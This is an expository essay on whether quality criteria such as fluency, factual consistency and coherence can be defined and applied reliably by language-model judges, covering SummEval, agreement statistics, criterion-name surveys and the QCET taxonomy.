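# Whether fluency, factuality and consistency can be defined reliably for language model judges

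## Judges, criteria and what it means to define a criterion reliably

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text. A researcher names a property and asks the model to score a text for it, or to pick which of two texts has more of it. Researchers use LLM judges largely because they cost less than human raters. Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT*, scored 1,600 news summaries for about $3 and estimated that human raters would have cost 10 to 20 times as much.

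The property a judge grades usually has an everyday name, such as fluency, factuality, consistency or coherence. No standard fixes what these words mean, though they seem self-explanatory. Two studies that both report "fluency" may therefore have measured different things, and a judge told to grade fluency may be responding to something else again. Whether these criteria can be defined reliably depends on what the judge is given and on what "reliably" means.

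### From prompt to score

An off-the-shelf language model can act as a judge without extra training. Everything it needs goes into one prompt: the text, the criterion (the one property to grade), usually a definition of that criterion, and a scale. A bare-bones prompt for fluency might run:

> Rate the fluency of the summary below from 1 (unreadable) to 5 (flawless).
> Fluency is how grammatical and well put together the individual sentences are.
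> Summary: [the summary goes here]
> Answer with a single number.

The model replies "4", and a program stores the score. If the criterion concerns accuracy, the prompt must also include the source article so that the judge can compare the text with it.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe language model judges that score one text at a time, compare two, or rank a whole list, with or without a reference answer. Many also produce a written explanation. The rubric, meaning the written instructions for a criterion, varies in length. A fluency prompt in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) has a full sentence for each of the five score levels. One of the wordings in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) is much shorter. It defines fluency as grammatical correctness plus readability and gives each level a label of two or three words.

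### SummEval and its four aspects

A lot of the evidence about judges comes from a single dataset. For *SummEval* (2020), Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues took 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and collected a summary of each from 16 different summarization models. Three experts, all of whom had written about summarization themselves, and five crowd workers then rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four aspects. Condensed to a line each, the definitions are:

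- **Coherence:** the quality of all the sentences together, and whether they build into an organised whole.
- **Consistency:** factual alignment with the article, so that the summary contains only statements the article entails.
- **Fluency:** the quality of individual sentences, free of formatting problems, capitalisation errors and obvious grammatical mistakes.
- **Relevance:** the selection of important content from the article, without redundancy or excess.

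"Consistency" here refers only to the relation between a summary and its source, which other researchers call faithfulness. A summary that accurately repeats a mistake in the article should still get a 5. The definition doesn't cover whether the summary contradicts itself.

A summary can be consistent with its source without being fluent. One summary, about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, has its facts right but is repetitive, at one point using the word "camera" three times in a row. The experts gave it an average of 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. The crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8, and Fabbri and colleagues concluded that the workers had mistaken the repetition for a factual problem. Over the whole dataset, the crowd's average scores had almost no correlation with the experts', even though both groups had worked from the same instructions.

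Researchers who build a judge now routinely run it on these summaries and compare its scores with the experts' averages, so the experts' reading of the four definitions has become a kind of reference standard.

### How common judges are, and how often anyone checks them

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025, then analysed the 3,334 papers on the main text-generation tasks. Fewer than 1% of those published before 2023 used an LLM judge. In 2025, 46% did, more than the 43% that used human evaluation.

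Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked their judge against human ratings, or about one in three of those that used a judge. Over the whole period, 254 of 679 did. Many of the others could have done so with little extra work, since 179 papers collected both judge scores and human ratings but reported no comparison, and about three quarters of those measured at least one criterion both ways. These counts were extracted automatically, but human annotators who reviewed a sample of 90 papers agreed with the extraction 88.9% of the time on whether a paper contained such a check. Where checks exist, judge scores match human ratings less closely on aspects like fluency than on overall quality.

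### Reliability, validity and the numbers that stand for them

Reliability is how far repeated or independent scorings of the same text agree. Validity is how far the scores reflect the criterion they're supposed to measure. An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a judge with instructions to grade fluency actually awards one point for every 20 words:

| Summary | Length in words | Experts' fluency score | Judge, first run | Judge, second run |
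|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 100 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 60 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 20 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 80 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The two runs match perfectly, so the judge is perfectly reliable, but its correlation with the experts is zero. Someone who saw only the last two columns would have no reason to suspect a problem.

A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from 1 (perfectly together) through 0 (no such relationship) to −1 (one rises as the other falls). Pearson's version uses the size of the scores, while Spearman's and Kendall's use only their order. None of the three measures whether the scores match. If the experts give four texts 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 even though they disagree on every text.

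Krippendorff's alpha does care. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it,

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement actually observed between scores for the same text, and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if the scores had nothing to do with the texts. For ordinary numerical scores, disagreement means the average squared gap. In the example just given, every gap is one point, so Dₒ is 1. Pairing up all eight scores at random gives a Dₑ of about 3.43, and alpha comes out at 0.71. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the raters might as well have drawn their scores from a hat. Social scientists commonly want at least 0.8, and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

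Correcting for chance can change an agreement score a lot. In one of Krippendorff's worked examples, two raters label ten items 0 or 1 and match on six of them. Because 14 of their 20 labels are 0, they would match about 56% of the time by chance, so alpha is only 0.095. Alpha also depends on whether near misses count for less than wide ones. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) had five people rate news articles on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.76 when near misses counted for less and 0.48 when every mismatch counted equally.

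SummEval's annotators agreed less than its status as a benchmark might suggest. The experts' alpha was 0.41 on their first pass and rose to 0.71 after they reviewed the cases where they were far apart, with each other's scores in view. The first figure is probably the better guide to how much agreement the written definitions produce on their own. The crowd workers' alpha was 0.49, slightly above the experts' first pass, but they gave similar scores on all four aspects.

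A judge can also give the same text a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next, because language models generate text partly at random. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) found an alpha of 0.587 between repeated samples from GPT-4 on SummEval, against 0.659 between human annotators. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the figure is weak evidence about current models, but it is still easy to check a judge's consistency by running it repeatedly.

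These coefficients depend on how much the texts differ as well as on how well the judge performs. If the texts are all about equally fluent, Dₑ is small, and a few trivial disagreements are enough to make alpha low. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, showed a similar problem with KR-20, a related coefficient that measures how consistent the items on a checklist are with one another. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on short science answers got 0.522, while a set of verdicts with no errors got 0.523. In simulation, changing only how varied the answers were moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 while the judge's error rate stayed the same. A low value might therefore reflect a vague definition, a sloppy judge or just similar texts.

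### Three senses of "reliably defined"

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, borrow a scheme from political science that separates a broad concept, the specific definition a researcher adopts, the procedure for scoring it, and the resulting scores. Things can go wrong at each step along that chain, and "reliably defined" can accordingly mean at least three things:

- **(a)** The name means the same in different studies.
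- **(b)** Different readers apply the definition alike.
- **(c)** The score moves with the defined property and with nothing else.

Sense (a) can fail even when everyone uses the same dataset. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues compared the instructions that three groups gave their judges for SummEval's fluency ratings. One prompt had its own definition, which covered spelling, punctuation and word choice, and a scale from 1 to 3. Another had no definition. The third, from *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023), kept SummEval's wording but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", which is properly a term for a problem with speech. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) traced the 1-to-3 prompt to G-Eval, a widely used set of judge prompts, and found that the prompt's scale and criteria significantly lowered the correlation with human ratings when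 ChatGPT had to analyse each summary before scoring it. The names of criteria can differ too. Gao and colleagues replaced "consistency" with "faithfulness" in their basic prompt, because without a definition the original word didn't convey what SummEval meant by it.

The "readers" in sense (b) may be people, different models, or one model on different runs. Hayes and Krippendorff call this sense reproducibility, meaning that independent observers working from common instructions should produce the same data within a tolerable margin. Some definitions produce more agreement than others, even on a single text. For one garbled football summary that Gao and colleagues reproduce from SummEval, the three experts all scored consistency 1 but scored fluency 4, 2 and 3.

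People can agree on a definition and still apply it differently, so (a) can hold while (b) fails. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summarization in several languages, reports that annotators in earlier trials with SummEval's four criteria showed roughly zero agreement. They had trouble telling the criteria apart, and the researchers cut the list to coherence and consistency.

Sense (c) is the most demanding because it requires the score to change when an edit changes the property and to stay the same when an edit doesn't. Researchers usually check this with a perturbation test, in which they damage a text in one known respect and see which scores fall. If breaking the grammar lowers the fluency score but leaves the factuality score unchanged, the two criteria have what psychologists call discriminant validity.

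In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven judges kept their verdicts when an edit didn't change the right answer and changed them when it did. The criterion was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, and human annotators decided which edits changed the answer. The researchers set the cut-off for a verdict so that judges kept it at least 90% of the time when they should. On average, the judges kept their verdict in 94.5% of those cases, but changed it in only 31.9% of the cases where it should have changed. Deleting a hedge such as "may" flipped the verdict about one time in five. Small edits to scientific claims are a hard test, and the result may not carry over to fluency. Still, it's a good reason to distrust stability on its own, since a judge that gave every text the same score would be perfectly stable.

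Agreement between judges isn't enough either. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an evaluation meant to count the falsehoods that language models asserted while working as a team. The judge's question covered any statement incompatible with the facts, so a model was also marked down for reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the same error when their labels went through the same scoring. This is (b) without (c), and a stronger judge wouldn't have fixed it because the question was at fault. The errors were also more common in some of the conditions under comparison than in others, so they biased the result instead of just adding noise.

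(b) and (c) can also hold without (a). If one team defines fluency as grammar alone and another defines it as grammar plus natural word choice, their fluency scores won't be comparable, even if each team measures its own version very well.

The senses aren't fully independent, though. A score that changes with the reader depends on something other than the property, so a bad enough failure of (b) is also a failure of (c). Testing (c) also requires some human agreement. Chen and colleagues had planned to include edits that add a harmless explanatory phrase, which shouldn't change the verdict. They had to drop these edits because their annotators couldn't agree on whether the phrase changed what the sentence claimed.

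## Why the same name can stand for different criteria

Checking whether a name means the same thing in different studies, sense (a), requires reading many papers and working out what each one measured, rather than running an experiment. The largest attempt covers human evaluations from before LLM judges existed, but evaluations with LLM judges now use much of the same vocabulary.

### Twenty years of criterion names

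Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, started with all 578 papers from the main language generation conferences between 2000 and 2019. A search for words like "human" and "eval" left 217, and closer reading left 165 that reported a human evaluation. These papers contained 478 evaluations, or about three per paper, counting each criterion separately.

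For each evaluation, annotators copied the criterion's name, its definition and the question that raters answered. They also described in their own words what the paper had actually measured. The researchers then grouped the evaluations by what they seemed to measure, regardless of name. The 478 evaluations used 204 names but fell into 71 groups.

Many of the names were redundant, and many were also ambiguous. "Clarity" covered 4 different criteria or combinations of criteria, "naturalness" 6, "coherence" 8, "readability" 10 and "fluency" 15. Some of these meanings are very different. "Readability" sometimes meant how useful a text was for a task, and "coherence" could mean fluency and grammaticality together.

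The questions put to raters often mixed criteria too. Fifty referred to at least two criteria, and some to as many as four. If raters are asked how grammatical and readable a text is, they have no good answer for one that is grammatical but hard to read, and two raters may weigh grammar and readability differently. The short fluency definition from *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* has the same problem.

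Annotators often had very little information about what an evaluation measured. Of the 478 evaluations, 279 had no definition of the criterion, 311 had no question or prompt, and 98 had not even a name for the criterion. Even in the final round, after plenty of practice, annotators needed 25 to 30 minutes per paper.

Judge studies should do better here, because a judge can't run without a written prompt and researchers can publish it, but they don't always do so. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni and colleagues list incomplete reporting of prompts among the common gaps in judge papers, along with vague model descriptions such as "ChatGPT" with no version.

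### How far to trust the count of 71

Howcroft and colleagues tested twice whether their annotators agreed with one another, each time on ten papers from outside the survey. An annotator could find several criteria in one paper, so the researchers computed Krippendorff's alpha with a measure of disagreement designed for sets, the Jaccard distance:

d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of labels that two annotators chose. The fraction is the number of labels both chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one annotator chose grammaticality and the other chose grammaticality and readability, they share one label out of two, and the distance is 0.5. If they share no labels, the distance is 1.

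In the first test, five annotators labelled which criterion each paper had measured, and alpha was 0.20. After the team rewrote its guidelines, alpha in the second test was 0.12 for all nine annotators working alone, 0.19 for four pairs who had to agree on joint answers, and 0.25 for the five annotators whose labels were closest to everyone else's. Even 0.25 is probably too high, because those five were selected for their agreement. The same five reached 0.71 on what task a system performed and 0.73 on what type of data the raters produced, so they could read papers consistently when the information was there.

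The fine-grained labels are part of the problem. The survey separates understandability (whether a reader can understand a text) from clarity (whether they can do so easily). If one annotator chooses understandability and the other chooses clarity, the distance between them is 1, the same as if they had chosen clarity and spelling. Howcroft and colleagues also blame missing definitions and the practice of mapping one name to several criteria, which makes an exact match harder.

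The figure of 71 is therefore one team's best reading of the literature, and another team might well have ended up with 50 or 100. The counts of 10 and 15 meanings are probably too high, though it's unclear by how much, because annotators can classify identical definitions differently. If two papers define readability identically, but one annotator files the first under clarity and another files the second under understandability, the results will show two meanings of "readability" instead of one. The team revised its guidelines once more before the final round but didn't test agreement again.

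But the low agreement also supports the survey's main criticism. The annotators were specialists with written guidelines and nearly half an hour per paper, and they often couldn't agree on what a paper had measured. An ordinary reader who sees a fluency score of 4.2 in a results table is much less likely to know what it measures. The counts of missing definitions and prompts don't depend on the 71 groups, and they would be enough to support the criticism on their own.

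### From a list to a taxonomy

Howcroft and colleagues offered their 71 criteria as a first step rather than a standard. They thought a standard should draw on research in other fields, such as the long history of work on readability. Four years later, Belz, Mille and colleagues (2024) reported that names and definitions still varied widely. They conceded that the 2020 list was unwieldy and hard to learn, and presented a searchable taxonomy in its place, the Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy (QCET).

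To expand the taxonomy, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*, surveyed another 120 papers from 2022 to 2024, this time including automatic metrics and systems that don't generate text. This brought the total to 933 evaluations and the taxonomy to 114 criteria. (The same researchers' longer account, *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (2025), has 111.) The 455 new evaluations added only 19 criteria, nearly all from automatic metrics, which the researchers take as good evidence that QCET covers most of what people in the field measure.

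To find out what an evaluation measured, QCET's users ask, "What does this evaluation consider a better system to be?" The answer should leave out all details of the experiment. Belz and colleagues compare two very different-looking studies. In one, eight people booked flights by talking to a computer. In the other, 200 paid participants carried out difficult web searches with one of two search algorithms. Both studies timed the participants, so in both a better system is one that lets people finish a task faster. QCET calls this criterion Task Completion Speed.

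The researchers separate the criterion from the evaluation mode and the experimental design. The mode includes whether raters score one system at a time or compare several. The design includes how many raters there are and which texts they see. If one judge scores summaries for fluency from 1 to 5 and another picks the more fluent of two, the mode differs but the criterion can still be the same.

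The tree then sorts criteria in three steps. It starts with the frame of reference, meaning whatever an evaluator has to compare the output with:

| Frame of reference | What the evaluator needs besides the output | Example of a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Output alone | Nothing | Grammaticality |
| Input | The material that the system worked from | Consistency with Input |
| Target output | A model answer, drawn from the same kind of data as the system's training examples | Similarity to Target Outputs |
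| External | Something outside the system, such as the real world, a database or a user | Factual Truth |

This step already separates several criteria with similar names. Checking whether a summary contradicts itself requires only the summary, and QCET calls this criterion Internal Consistency. Checking whether it contradicts the article also requires the article, and checking whether it's true requires some way of finding out about the world.

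The second step is the type of quality, of which there are three:

- **Correctness** criteria rest on errors that someone can count, such as spelling mistakes. It's possible to say exactly when a text is perfect, namely when it has no errors.
- **Goodness** criteria have a better end but no definite maximum. A text might contain nothing that trips a reader up and still become more fluent with a different word or sentence structure.
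- **Feature** criteria have no better end in general. Simplicity is good in a system that simplifies text, but a story generator may need more complexity. Sometimes the aim is to hit a particular level, as when a system describes graphs for readers of different ages.

By this test, SummEval's fluency is close to a correctness criterion, because its definition is mostly a list of errors to avoid. QCET's Fluency is a goodness criterion. This difference doesn't settle whether errors are easier to score than goodness.

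The last step of the tree classifies a criterion by whether it concerns form (how something is expressed), content (what is expressed), or the output as a whole. Grammaticality concerns form, because a grammatical sentence can be nonsense. Clarity concerns the whole output, because either clumsy wording or muddled content can make the output unclear.

### Working "naturalness" through the tree

Belz and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a 2018 study by Novikova and colleagues, who collected human ratings of three systems that turn data into sentences. One of the criteria was "naturalness". The paper didn't define it, but it did give the question that raters answered on a six-point scale: "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?" The steps are:

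1. **Frame of reference.** The raters could see the input data and a rival system's sentence, but the question mentions neither. This makes it a criterion for the output alone.
2. **Type.** The question doesn't ask about errors, and nobody could say in general when a sentence is as native-like as possible, so correctness is out. More native-like is always better here, so it isn't a feature. That leaves goodness.
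3. **Aspect.** Both wording and meaning can make a sentence sound foreign, and the question doesn't single out either. The criterion applies to the output as a whole.
4. **Criterion.** This branch contains Humanlikeness. The question is narrower, because it asks about native speakers in particular, and QCET has a more specific entry under Humanlikeness called Native Speaker Likeness.

Searching QCET for the word "naturalness" would have led to a different branch. QCET puts Naturalness under the external frame of reference, because whether something is natural to say depends on the situation. A question about someone's overdrawn bank account may be perfect English, but it would be strange in the middle of a recipe.

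When a criterion's name, definition and question disagree, the general rule is to interpret the scores by the question, because that is what the raters answered. Raters often don't see the criterion's name when they give a score. The rule is harder to apply to an LLM judge, because its prompt usually contains both the name and the definition, and either could affect the score.

Deciding the frame by what the question mentions can also miss things that influence the ratings. Belz and colleagues accept that the input and the rival sentence may have affected the ratings even though the question didn't mention them. Similarly, a judge that only has to grade fluency could be influenced by the source article if it is in the prompt.

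### The case for a standard vocabulary

Belz and colleagues argue that researchers can't draw conclusions across independent studies until they know which evaluations are comparable. They find it hard to see a solution other than a standard set of names and definitions to which everyone can link their own.

The first half of this is convincing, but the second half is a bit too strong. To compare two studies, a reader only needs to know which questions were used in each, and can put them side by side if both sets of full prompts are published. Howcroft and colleagues similarly urged researchers in 2020 to report the name, the definition and the exact wording of every question.

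A standard makes it more practical to compare large numbers of evaluations. Comparing each of the 933 evaluations behind QCET with every other one would take 434,778 comparisons, while linking each of them to a common list takes 933 links. Evaluations can still be compared without a standard. But a standard can't help when a paper doesn't report what its evaluators were asked, because there is nothing to link.

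There is also a legal argument for standard definitions. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of some powerful models, and the European Commission has asked standards bodies to work out how to assess compliance, including for several aspects of "accuracy". Regulators then need an objective way to decide whether a developer ran the evaluation the law requires. Belz and colleagues suggest writing QCET's criteria into such standards. Regulators would certainly need some definitions, but they might prefer a short list for each use to a general taxonomy with more than a hundred entries.

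### Describing usage and justifying it

QCET is based on existing research practice. It groups evaluations that measured the same thing and, where possible, gives each group the name that most researchers used. This could preserve bad practice, for instance if most researchers measure something unhelpful under the name "informativeness".

Belz and colleagues reply that a list of what people *should* measure is very hard to justify objectively, because it would rest at best on theory from outside the field and at worst on somebody's intuition. This is a fair point, but it is in tension with the 2020 survey, which shares two authors with the QCET papers and called for a standard that draws on other fields.

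QCET is also partly prescriptive. Researchers often say "fluency" when they mean grammaticality, so a dictionary of actual usage would list that as one of the word's meanings. But Belz and colleagues discuss a paper that defined fluency as being "grammatical and syntactically well-formed", and conclude that it didn't evaluate fluency at all. Their conclusion prescribes how people should use the word. It may well be sensible, but they can't justify it by appealing to how researchers already use the word.

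The gap matters more when someone uses the taxonomy to plan a new evaluation. Belz and colleagues imagine a company that wants to summarize the highlights of holiday accommodation in good language. A real study of this task chose Grammaticality. Belz and colleagues think Humanlikeness would also be a good choice, and leave the decision to the developers' own view of quality. A stiff but flawless summary would do well on Grammaticality and perhaps badly on Humanlikeness, so the choice could change which system wins. The taxonomy shows the choice clearly but gives no reason to prefer either criterion.

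In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni and colleagues advise people who build judges to take criteria from earlier work by evaluation experts instead of making up their own, and to explain how they validated any new ones. They also want a check that a borrowed definition still suits the new setting. This advice seems right.

### Definitions that repeat the name

QCET's definition of Fluency is that a better system produces more fluent outputs, which doesn't explain what "fluent" means. Several other entries, including those for readability and informativeness, are circular in the same way.

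Belz and colleagues deliberately avoid defining one criterion with words that name another, because that is how the confusion arose. If the definition of fluency mentioned grammar, raters might grade grammar. The taxonomy's notes give some of the missing detail. They describe fluent text as text that flows and doesn't make the reader stop abruptly, and add that a string of very short, repetitive sentences would be highly readable but not fluent.

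The notes help whoever is choosing a criterion, but the rater doesn't see them. QCET's sample questions follow a template that amounts to "To what degree is this text fluent?" Its example of a fluency evaluation in practice is an LLM judge, prompted to give a score from 1 to 5 with no explanation of the word "fluency". A judge given such a prompt has to rely on whatever it learned about fluency in training.

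Belz and colleagues open with three papers from 2020 that all claim to measure fluency. Two of them explain the term, and the researchers decide that both measured something else. They assign only the third to Fluency, even though it doesn't explain the term and, according to a footnote, what it measured is unclear.

Circularity is mostly a problem for goodness criteria. A rater given "fewer spelling errors" or "fewer real-world untruths" (QCET's definition of Factual Truth) knows what to look for.

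### A shared name and a shared application

Even a perfect definition wouldn't guarantee sense (b), that people apply it alike. The 2020 annotators shared a list of criteria and guidelines, but their alpha was at most 0.25. SummEval's experts also disagreed at first, despite sharing written definitions.

Belz and colleagues, who developed QCET, have themselves been inconsistent in using criterion names. One of their three fluency papers assessed whether a text follows the grammar and accords with correct logic. Using the 2020 list, they classified this as Grammaticality plus Coherence, but later in the same account they describe it as Grammaticality plus "Logicality", which isn't among the taxonomy's criteria for output alone. The change makes some sense, because the 2020 definition of coherence mentioned logic and the 2025 one covers only whether the content hangs together. But it also means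 that the meaning of a standard name changed within five years. In the conference version, they list coherence as a matter of content and also use it as their example of a property of the whole output. These are small slips, but if the people who defined the criteria sometimes use them inconsistently, others will too.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) offers some direct evidence that spelling out a criterion seems to improve one part of a judge's reliability but do little for another. When judges were given more detailed instructions on a dataset of conversations, their scores changed less with the wording of the prompt, but their ability to tell better texts from worse ones hardly improved.

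Belz and colleagues could answer that differences in application belong to the experiment and not to the criterion, which is the distinction they set out to draw. But they also predict that two well-designed evaluations of the same criterion, on the same systems, task and data, will usually agree on which system is better. A good test of the project would be whether pairs of studies that share a QCET entry agree more often than pairs that share only a name. The worked examples show how to classify a study, but they can't establish whether the prediction holds.

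### Whether judge papers use the taxonomy

So far QCET seems to have been more useful for studying judge papers than for writing them. Yang and colleagues collected 7,418 different strings that papers from 2020 to 2025 used to name criteria for judges and human raters, and had a language model assign each one to a QCET entry. They had to add six entries, including creativity, empathy and the absence of toxic content. Two annotators checked a sample of 155 assignments and gave them average marks of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5.

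However, the language model was given only the names, and relying on names alone fails in the "naturalness" example. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The bare word "consistency" occurs 93 times among the judge criteria they file under Internal Consistency, although SummEval uses the word in a sense that belongs under Consistency with Input. Some of those 93 are probably misfiled, and identifying them would require the original prompts.

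*PublicAgent* (2025), a paper about AI agents that analyse public data, uses a judge prompt to compare two reports on several criteria, including "Factual Consistency". For this criterion, the judge must decide which report "maintains better internal logic without contradictions". Under QCET's rule, the question takes priority over the name, so this is Internal Consistency. A report whose figures were all invented could still win on this criterion, provided the figures didn't contradict each other. Yang and colleagues classify the string "factual consistency" as Factual Truth, so their method would probably have misclassified this criterion.

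There is little sign that judge builders choose their criteria from the QCET taxonomy. *LLJ Cards* would be a natural place to recommend it, but the guidance there tells readers to consult earlier expert work and doesn't name QCET. The taxonomy is still fairly new, so this may change.

Some recent work is moving away from fixed criteria. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, describes a judging method called DeCE, in which a language model derives separate criteria for each question from its reference answer. In a test on legal questions, DeCE's scores were much closer to those of four legal experts than an ordinary language model judge's were. *Learning to judge* (2026) goes further and has language models generate their own criteria. The criteria were sensible and each model could apply its own consistently, though scoring became less reliable on factual material.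 Such criteria may suit the task better than a standard list, but they will make studies harder to compare because they can change with every question or model.

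## Fluency

Dictionaries define fluency as a person's ability to speak or write a language easily and well. Language teachers often contrast it with accuracy, since a fluent speaker can make occasional mistakes. Researchers who evaluate language models apply the word to texts, and many use it to mean that a text contains no mistakes.

*Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (Liang and Li, 2021) collected definitions from dictionaries, teaching materials and 105 papers on chatbots. "Fluency" was the second most common criterion in the papers, but nearly half the time it meant grammaticality or naturalness. Some raters judged whether each sentence was grammatical, others how naturally the chatbot spoke English, and others how likely a human was to have written the reply. Liang and Li recommended "readability" instead, because they thought fluency described the chatbot's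 ability and not the quality of a single reply.

### Fluency and its neighbours

In their 2020 survey, Howcroft and colleagues defined fluency as how well a text flows, as opposed to being a series of unconnected parts. Four other criteria overlap with it. The definitions below follow that survey and QCET, and the example sentences are invented.

| Neighbour | Meaning | Fluent, but fails the neighbour | Passes the neighbour, but isn't fluent |
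|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | Free of grammatical errors | "The list of names and addresses were on the desk." | "The report the committee the minister appointed wrote was late." |
| Readability | Easy to read, with common words and short, simple sentences | "The kinase phosphorylates serine residues on the receptor's tail, which triggers internalisation." | "The dog ran. The dog sat. The dog ate. The dog slept." |
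| Naturalness | Likely to come from a native speaker in that situation | "I should be most grateful if you would pass the ketchup." (to a five-year-old) | "So I was, um, I mean, we were, no, wait." (in conversation) |
| Human-likeness | Something a human could have produced | "As a language model, I don't have a favourite colour." | "I am living here since five years." |

The same sentences show that grammaticality, readability, human-likeness and naturalness are different properties. The committee sentence is grammatical but hard to read. The ketchup request is grammatical, readable and human-like, but unnatural in that situation. The language model's answer is grammatical and readable, but no human would give it.

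Researchers draw these boundaries differently. The 2020 survey defined readability partly by whether the reader has to reread. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same test for fluency. A text drops to 3 out of 5 when its problems make the reader slow down or reread, but dense, technical prose can still get full marks. A judge prompt in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) gives the lowest fluency score to text that is choppy, awkward or hard to understand, so a well-written physics abstract could score poorly.

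Text can be more fluent but less human-like. Anand and colleagues gave the same human-written openings to two versions of each model: a base version, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version, trained further as an assistant. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the aligned versions' continuations and 9.2% of the base versions'. But human evaluators rated the aligned text 0.86 points higher for fluency on a five-point scale. A detector isn't a human reader, so this is only indirect evidence about human-likeness, but it is a good reason to treat the two qualities separately. The fluency rubric in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) combines them by reserving its top score for text that is "indistinguishable from high-quality human writing".

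### Fifteen groups and three definitions

Of the fifteen groups into which Howcroft and colleagues sorted papers on "fluency", seven measured a single criterion, such as grammaticality, readability, human-likeness or just how good the text was in general. The other eight measured combinations, such as grammaticality plus readability. Grammaticality features in seven of the fifteen groups, and fluency in the researchers' own sense in only three. (The published list contains one combination twice, so the true number may be fourteen.)

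Fluency was one of the most common names for a criterion, but only 17 of the 478 evaluations measured fluency as the researchers defined it, compared with 39 for grammaticality.

Belz and colleagues introduce QCET by contrasting three papers, which are a small sample of the variety in how fluency is defined. Yu and colleagues do little more than name it, Van de Cruys asks for well-formed grammar, and Pan and colleagues ask for correct grammar and logic. The sentence "She was born two years before her mother" is grammatical but illogical, so it meets Van de Cruys's definition and fails Pan and colleagues'. If given only the name, each rater has to decide whether a nonsensical sentence can be fluent.

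### One set of texts, three rankings

Disagreements like this matter most when they change which text scores highest. The table below scores three invented texts under three published definitions. The first is Van de Cruys's, applied as a count of grammatical errors. The second is Anand and colleagues' scale, which deducts only one point for a slip that doesn't make readers pause. The third comes from *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), a study of how to make models less toxic. Its judge prompt lists repetitive structures as a fault and gives "repetitive" as an example of text that should score zero.

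| Text | Grammatical errors (Van de Cruys) | Ease of reading, 1 to 5 (Anand and colleagues) | Faults including repetition, 0 to 2 (*Breaking Bad Tokens*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stilted:** "The rain having ceased, the undertaking by the children of a visit to the park occurred." | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Typo:** "Once the rain let up, the kids grabbed their coats and headed of to the park." | 1 | 4 | 2 |
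| **Repetitive:** "The kids went to the park when the rain stopped. The kids played in the park until it got dark. The kids left the park when it got cold." | 0 | 5 | 0 |

If only grammar counts, the stilted and repetitive texts tie for first. If ease of reading counts, the repetitive text ranks first and the stilted one last. If repetition counts as a fault, the text with the typo ranks first and the repetitive one last. A rater could reasonably move some of these scores by a point, but no single ranking fits all three definitions. If three systems each wrote in one of these styles, which one was the most "fluent" would depend on the definition the researchers chose.

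### Cases a definition has to settle

One-line definitions of fluency leave many cases undecided. Anand and colleagues' judge prompt adds eight clarifications to its definition, including ones on jargon, formatting and false claims.

**Repetition.** SummEval puts redundancy under relevance, but its experts gave the repetitive palace guard summary a low fluency score, which suggests that they counted repetition against fluency. QCET has a separate criterion for it, Nonredundancy. Anand and colleagues don't list repetition as a fault, so a model that produced the same good sentence fifty times might get full marks. Researchers who alter a model's internal workings, as in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, have good reason to count repetition, because the changes can damage the model and make it repeat itself.

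Fluency rubrics differ on whether simple, grammatical English deserves full marks. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) told raters to treat simple English as equally valid and to consider any grammatical English natural. Under the rubric in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, text loses a point if it lacks a native speaker's nuance or style. Its example is "The experiment demonstrated positive results, showing success in the implementation". Garces Arias and colleagues' raters would have had no reason to mark this sentence down, because it contains no grammatical error. *Lost in Translation* (2026) treats fluency as a spectrum from capitalisation to the coherence of a whole text, and borrows a rubric for English learners' essays. That rubric scores vocabulary separately, so plain words could lower a text's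 score.

The passive voice raises the same issue. A passive sentence is grammatical, so it loses no points under Garces Arias and colleagues' rule. Under a rubric that rewards style, its score depends on whether the particular judge penalizes passives, and a judge that does could mark down most scientific abstracts for following their genre's conventions.

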